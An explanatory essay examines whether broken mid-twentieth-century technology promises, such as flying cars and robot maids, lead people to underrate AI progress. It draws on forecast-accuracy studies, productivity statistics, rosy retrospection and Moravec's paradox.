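People who use AI every day compare each model with the one before it, while others compare AI with the future they expected as children. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reported that by 2000 machines would produce so much that every American would in effect be independently wealthy. By one estimate, even families without work would have $30,000–40,000 a year, or roughly $160,000–210,000 in 2000 prices.

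The last of the popular explanations is that broken promises like this one have taught people to expect too little of AI. They supposedly reason as follows:

1. In the middle of the twentieth century, forecasters promised flying cars, cheap energy and household robots.
2. None of these arrived.
3. Therefore, either technology has stalled or forecasts about it are mostly hype.
4. Therefore, forecasts of rapid progress in AI are probably wrong too.

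### Three complaints about the missing future

The anthropologist David Graeber was eight when people first landed on the Moon, and worked out that he would be 39 in the year 2000. In *Of flying cars and the declining rate of profit*, Graeber (2012) recalled that he hadn't expected to see everything in his science fiction books, but it had never occurred to him that he would see none of it. He denied that he had been naive, because people who read Jules Verne and H. G. Wells in 1900 imagined flying machines, submarines and television, and by 1960 they had them.

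Graeber blamed capitalism and bureaucracy. He argued that employers moved factories to countries with cheap labour instead of automating them, governments directed research towards weapons and surveillance, and scientists spent their time applying for grants. He admitted that this didn't explain everything, because well-funded military research hadn't produced the expected ray guns and killer robots either.

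Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was also disappointed, though his politics were different. The New Yorker quotes him as complaining, "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters" (the old length limit on Twitter posts), and says he considered regulators an obvious culprit. In 2011 his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, published a manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, which instead blamed other investors for abandoning ambitious technology in the late 1990s. This diagnosis suited the firm's business, since it was looking for ambitious start-ups to fund.

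In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall concludes that no technological or economic obstacle to flying cars remains. He bought an aeroplane and learned to fly it, partly to find out whether ordinary people could manage a flying car. By 1933 an American company had built an aircraft that could land vertically, fold up its rotor blades and drive on the street. Hall attributes the lack of progress since then to energy. The energy available to each American grew by about 2% a year until the 1970s, then stopped growing, and he thinks the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s all depended on that growth. He blames activists for spreading a fear of energy, which he calls "ergophobia".

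Seliger (2020), in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a review of Hall's book, gives a simpler explanation for the lack of flying cars, which is that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and ends in catastrophe when it goes wrong. Air traffic may be another difficulty. By Hall's own figures, the United States has about 200,000 aircraft and nearly 300 million cars, so he accepts that flying cars would require an entirely new system of air traffic control. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a more enthusiastic review, also questions Hall's claim that activists with comfortable lives took up causes to find meaning. The reviewer asks why they didn't take up invention instead.

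### Scoring the promises

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business and direct broadcasts from satellites to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

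Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups, and about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. No other group was more than about 50% correct. Albright's explanation is that computing already had long-running trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, so forecasters could extend them.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident overall. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as having even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to a probability of 83%, so they must have given the 100 innovations on the main list probabilities above that. But Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so we can't tell whether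 45% was a bad score for a task this hard. Many of the forecasts were also vague, and the judges disagreed about them.

The economist John Kay compared the same forecasts with what happened. They included personal flying platforms and giant supersonic jets, but flying across the Atlantic took a passenger about as long in 1999 as in 1969. Kay argues that extrapolating the pace of change up to 1966 would have overestimated progress in nearly every field and underestimated it only in electronics. For example, Kahn and Wiener foresaw pocket telephones but expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer rather than their own computers.

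The superforecasters of 2022 made the same two errors, expecting too much of hydrogen and too little of AI. The argument's first two premises are therefore roughly true for transport and energy but mostly false for computing, which includes AI. Someone who discounts AI because flying cars never arrived is judging it by the record of the wrong field.

Early predictions about AI, such as Simon's, complicate this objection because they were as bad as any about transport. Good forecasts of cheaper chips and faster networks didn't help anyone predict when a machine would hold a conversation. AI has looked more like the rest of computing since researchers began to find steady trends in its performance.

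### Whether technology stalled

The economist Robert Gordon made the most detailed case for a slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He measured total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital:

| Period | Average growth per year in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

Gordon argues that the great inventions of the century before 1970 changed nearly every part of life, and that changes such as getting running water at home can happen only once. Computers and the Internet changed a narrower range of activities, mainly communication and entertainment, and on his account they raised productivity growth for only about a decade.

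In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists looked at the research behind the growth. They used the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

and estimated that American research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort had grown by a factor of 23. Computer chips showed the same pattern. The industry needed about 18 times as many researchers to double the density of a chip as it had in the early 1970s.

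Chips kept improving exponentially throughout that period because companies hired the extra researchers. Harder problems don't slow a field down if its resources grow fast enough. So Bloom and colleagues' results are a reason to watch how much money and talent go into AI, but they don't imply that AI will stall as flying cars did.

Some economists and writers deny that there was a stall. Works in Progress' *There was no great stagnation* (2022) argues that economic statistics miss much of the benefit of information technology. A free video call, for instance, adds almost nothing to measured output. Kay had already answered this kind of argument at the turn of the century. Statistics have always missed improvements in quality, he argued, so to explain a slowdown, economists would have to show that the statistics now miss much more than they used to. Kay also thought internet shopping was a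 minor novelty compared with the changes between 1860 and 1960. Someone who lived through that century saw cars, aeroplanes and electric light arrive, and may have survived only because of clean water and vaccination.

A slow period also doesn't have to last. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and his co-authors note that people have often worried about technology when growth was weak. During the Great Depression, the economist Alvin Hansen developed a theory of permanent stagnation, in the middle of what was, by Gordon's figures, the best half-century for American productivity. Founders Fund complained in 2011 that putting a kilogram into orbit still cost about $19,000, hardly less than in the 1960s. SpaceX, one of its investments, has since advertised prices of around $3,000 per kilogram for a fully loaded Falcon 9.

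The evidence for a slowdown in productivity after 1970 is strong, but it concerns the whole economy and is compatible with very fast progress in one field. Hall thinks the slowdown and the progress in computing may be connected, because money and talent moved into computing when energy-intensive technologies stopped advancing.

### Remembering the past too fondly

Disappointment also depends on what people remember. In 1997 the psychologists Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues reported that people who took a tour of Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday or a three-week bicycle trip enjoyed themselves less than they had expected to. Afterwards, the same people remembered enjoying themselves more than they had, an error psychologists call rosy retrospection.

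Memory can make people believe in a decline that never happened. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found in 2023 that people in at least 60 countries believed morality was declining. Yet when surveys over the years asked people how those around them currently behaved, the answers barely changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about the present, while the feelings attached to bad memories fade faster than those attached to good ones.

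People misremember the space age in a similar way. The historian Roger Launius reviewed polls from the 1960s and found that most Americans didn't think the Apollo programme was worth its cost, except in a poll taken around the time of the first landing. People who contrast today's caution with the boldness of the public in 1965 are partly wrong about how bold that public was.

Rosy retrospection could make the present look slow by making earlier progress look more exciting than it felt at the time. But the evidence for it concerns holidays and morals rather than technology. It may explain some of the emotion in the complaint about flying cars, but the complaint also has a factual basis in Gordon's statistics, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

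### From disappointment to low forecasts

People who believe that technology has stalled may not expect less of AI. In the manifesto where it lamented the missing future, Founders Fund also said AI was surprisingly underfunded and would probably be one of the most lucrative advances in history. The firm was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. Hall's plan for restarting progress relies on AI as well as nuclear power and machines built atom by atom. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration*, a more recent blog post, complains that public works now take decades but accepts that AI has moved very quickly.

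Thiel has been more doubtful about AI's effects. In June 2025 he told The New York Times that AI was roughly comparable to the Internet in the late 1990s and might not be enough to end the stagnation. He could hold this view of AI's impact and still expect AI systems to become much more capable.

None of these writers offers a survey or an experiment that connects disappointment with views of AI, so their essays show only that some people are disappointed. Graeber's version can be tested. He said the promise was made to people who were children between the 1950s and the 1980s. If breaking it lowers forecasts of AI, people of that generation should expect slower AI progress than younger people who know as much about AI. Researchers could also remind half of a group about failed predictions of flying cars, then ask everyone to forecast an AI benchmark score. They would need to ask for a forecast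 about another technology too, such as batteries, to find out whether the reminder affected views of AI in particular.

### A machine that talks but can't do the laundry

*The Jetsons*, an American cartoon that first aired in 1962, is about a family with a robot maid. It is set in 2062, so there is still time for such robots to arrive. Hall argues that the maid was a sensible extrapolation, because machines and factories had already removed about 90% of the housework that a woman did in 1862.

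In 2012 Graeber complained that there were no computers one could have an interesting conversation with, and no robots that could walk a dog or take clothes to the launderette. ChatGPT resolved the first complaint in 2022. Progress in robotics was much slower. Scientific American's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2015* noted that robots were still mostly confined to factories and other controlled settings, where safety cages separated them from workers. Someone who pictured AI as a robot maid could still have seen no sign of progress at home in 2023.

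Most people in 1962 would probably have expected the opposite order, because people find walking a dog easier than passing an exam. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

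Language models had a second advantage over robots, which was the enormous amount of text people had already written. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read what a large model learns from. No comparable record exists of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet glass. A robot's mistakes in a kitchen are also harder to undo than a chatbot's, because a dropped glass can break, while a bad sentence can be rewritten.

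Moravec's paradox is only a rule of thumb. It draws attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse, and ignores the many that are easy or hard for both. Waymo's taxis also show that machines can learn a difficult physical skill with enough data and engineering. But the paradox is a good reason not to judge software by the state of robotics, or robotics by the state of software. People still waiting for a robot maid may underrate what software can do, and people impressed by a chatbot may expect household robots too soon.

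### The case for discounting promises

Someone who knows little about AI can use past forecasters' results as evidence of how much to trust a confident forecast, and those results are poor. Kahn and Wiener made forecasts they were more than 83% sure of, and fewer than half came true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true, and that experts did hardly better than anyone else.

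The programmer Dan Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found even lower accuracy. He put Ray Kurzweil at 7%, Michio Kaku at 3% and Patrick Dixon at 10%. Caplan was the most accurate person in Luu's review, at 100%, mainly because he made cautious predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. His scepticism about ChatGPT came from the same method.

Such scores depend heavily on the scorer. Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86%, and Luu's 7% comes from the same list of predictions they cite. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more forgiving in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He commissioned a review of non-fiction predictions by three science fiction writers, most made at least 30 years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%, although some of Heinlein's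 correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would invent time travel. Karnofsky calls this record mediocre but not hopeless. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a reason to defend long-range forecasting. But even his figures would justify being much less confident in a prediction than a forecaster who claims to be 90% sure.

Steady trends still call for caution, because they can stop. Graeber notes that the fastest speed at which anyone had travelled rose from about 100 miles an hour in 1900 to about 25,000 in 1969, when Apollo 10 returned from the Moon. That is eight doublings, and METR's time horizon doubled only a few more times than that between GPT-3 and GPT-5. At the same rate, the record would have reached about 780,000 miles an hour by 2012, when Graeber was writing, but Apollo 10 still held it. The trend had depended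 on a succession of new machines and, at the end, on a race with the Soviet Union that the United States stopped paying for once it had won.

Wise found that predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change, so a poor record of promises is a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions, not for confidence that little will happen. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself, which suggests discounting a claim that AI will make everyone rich more heavily than a claim about AI's test scores next year.
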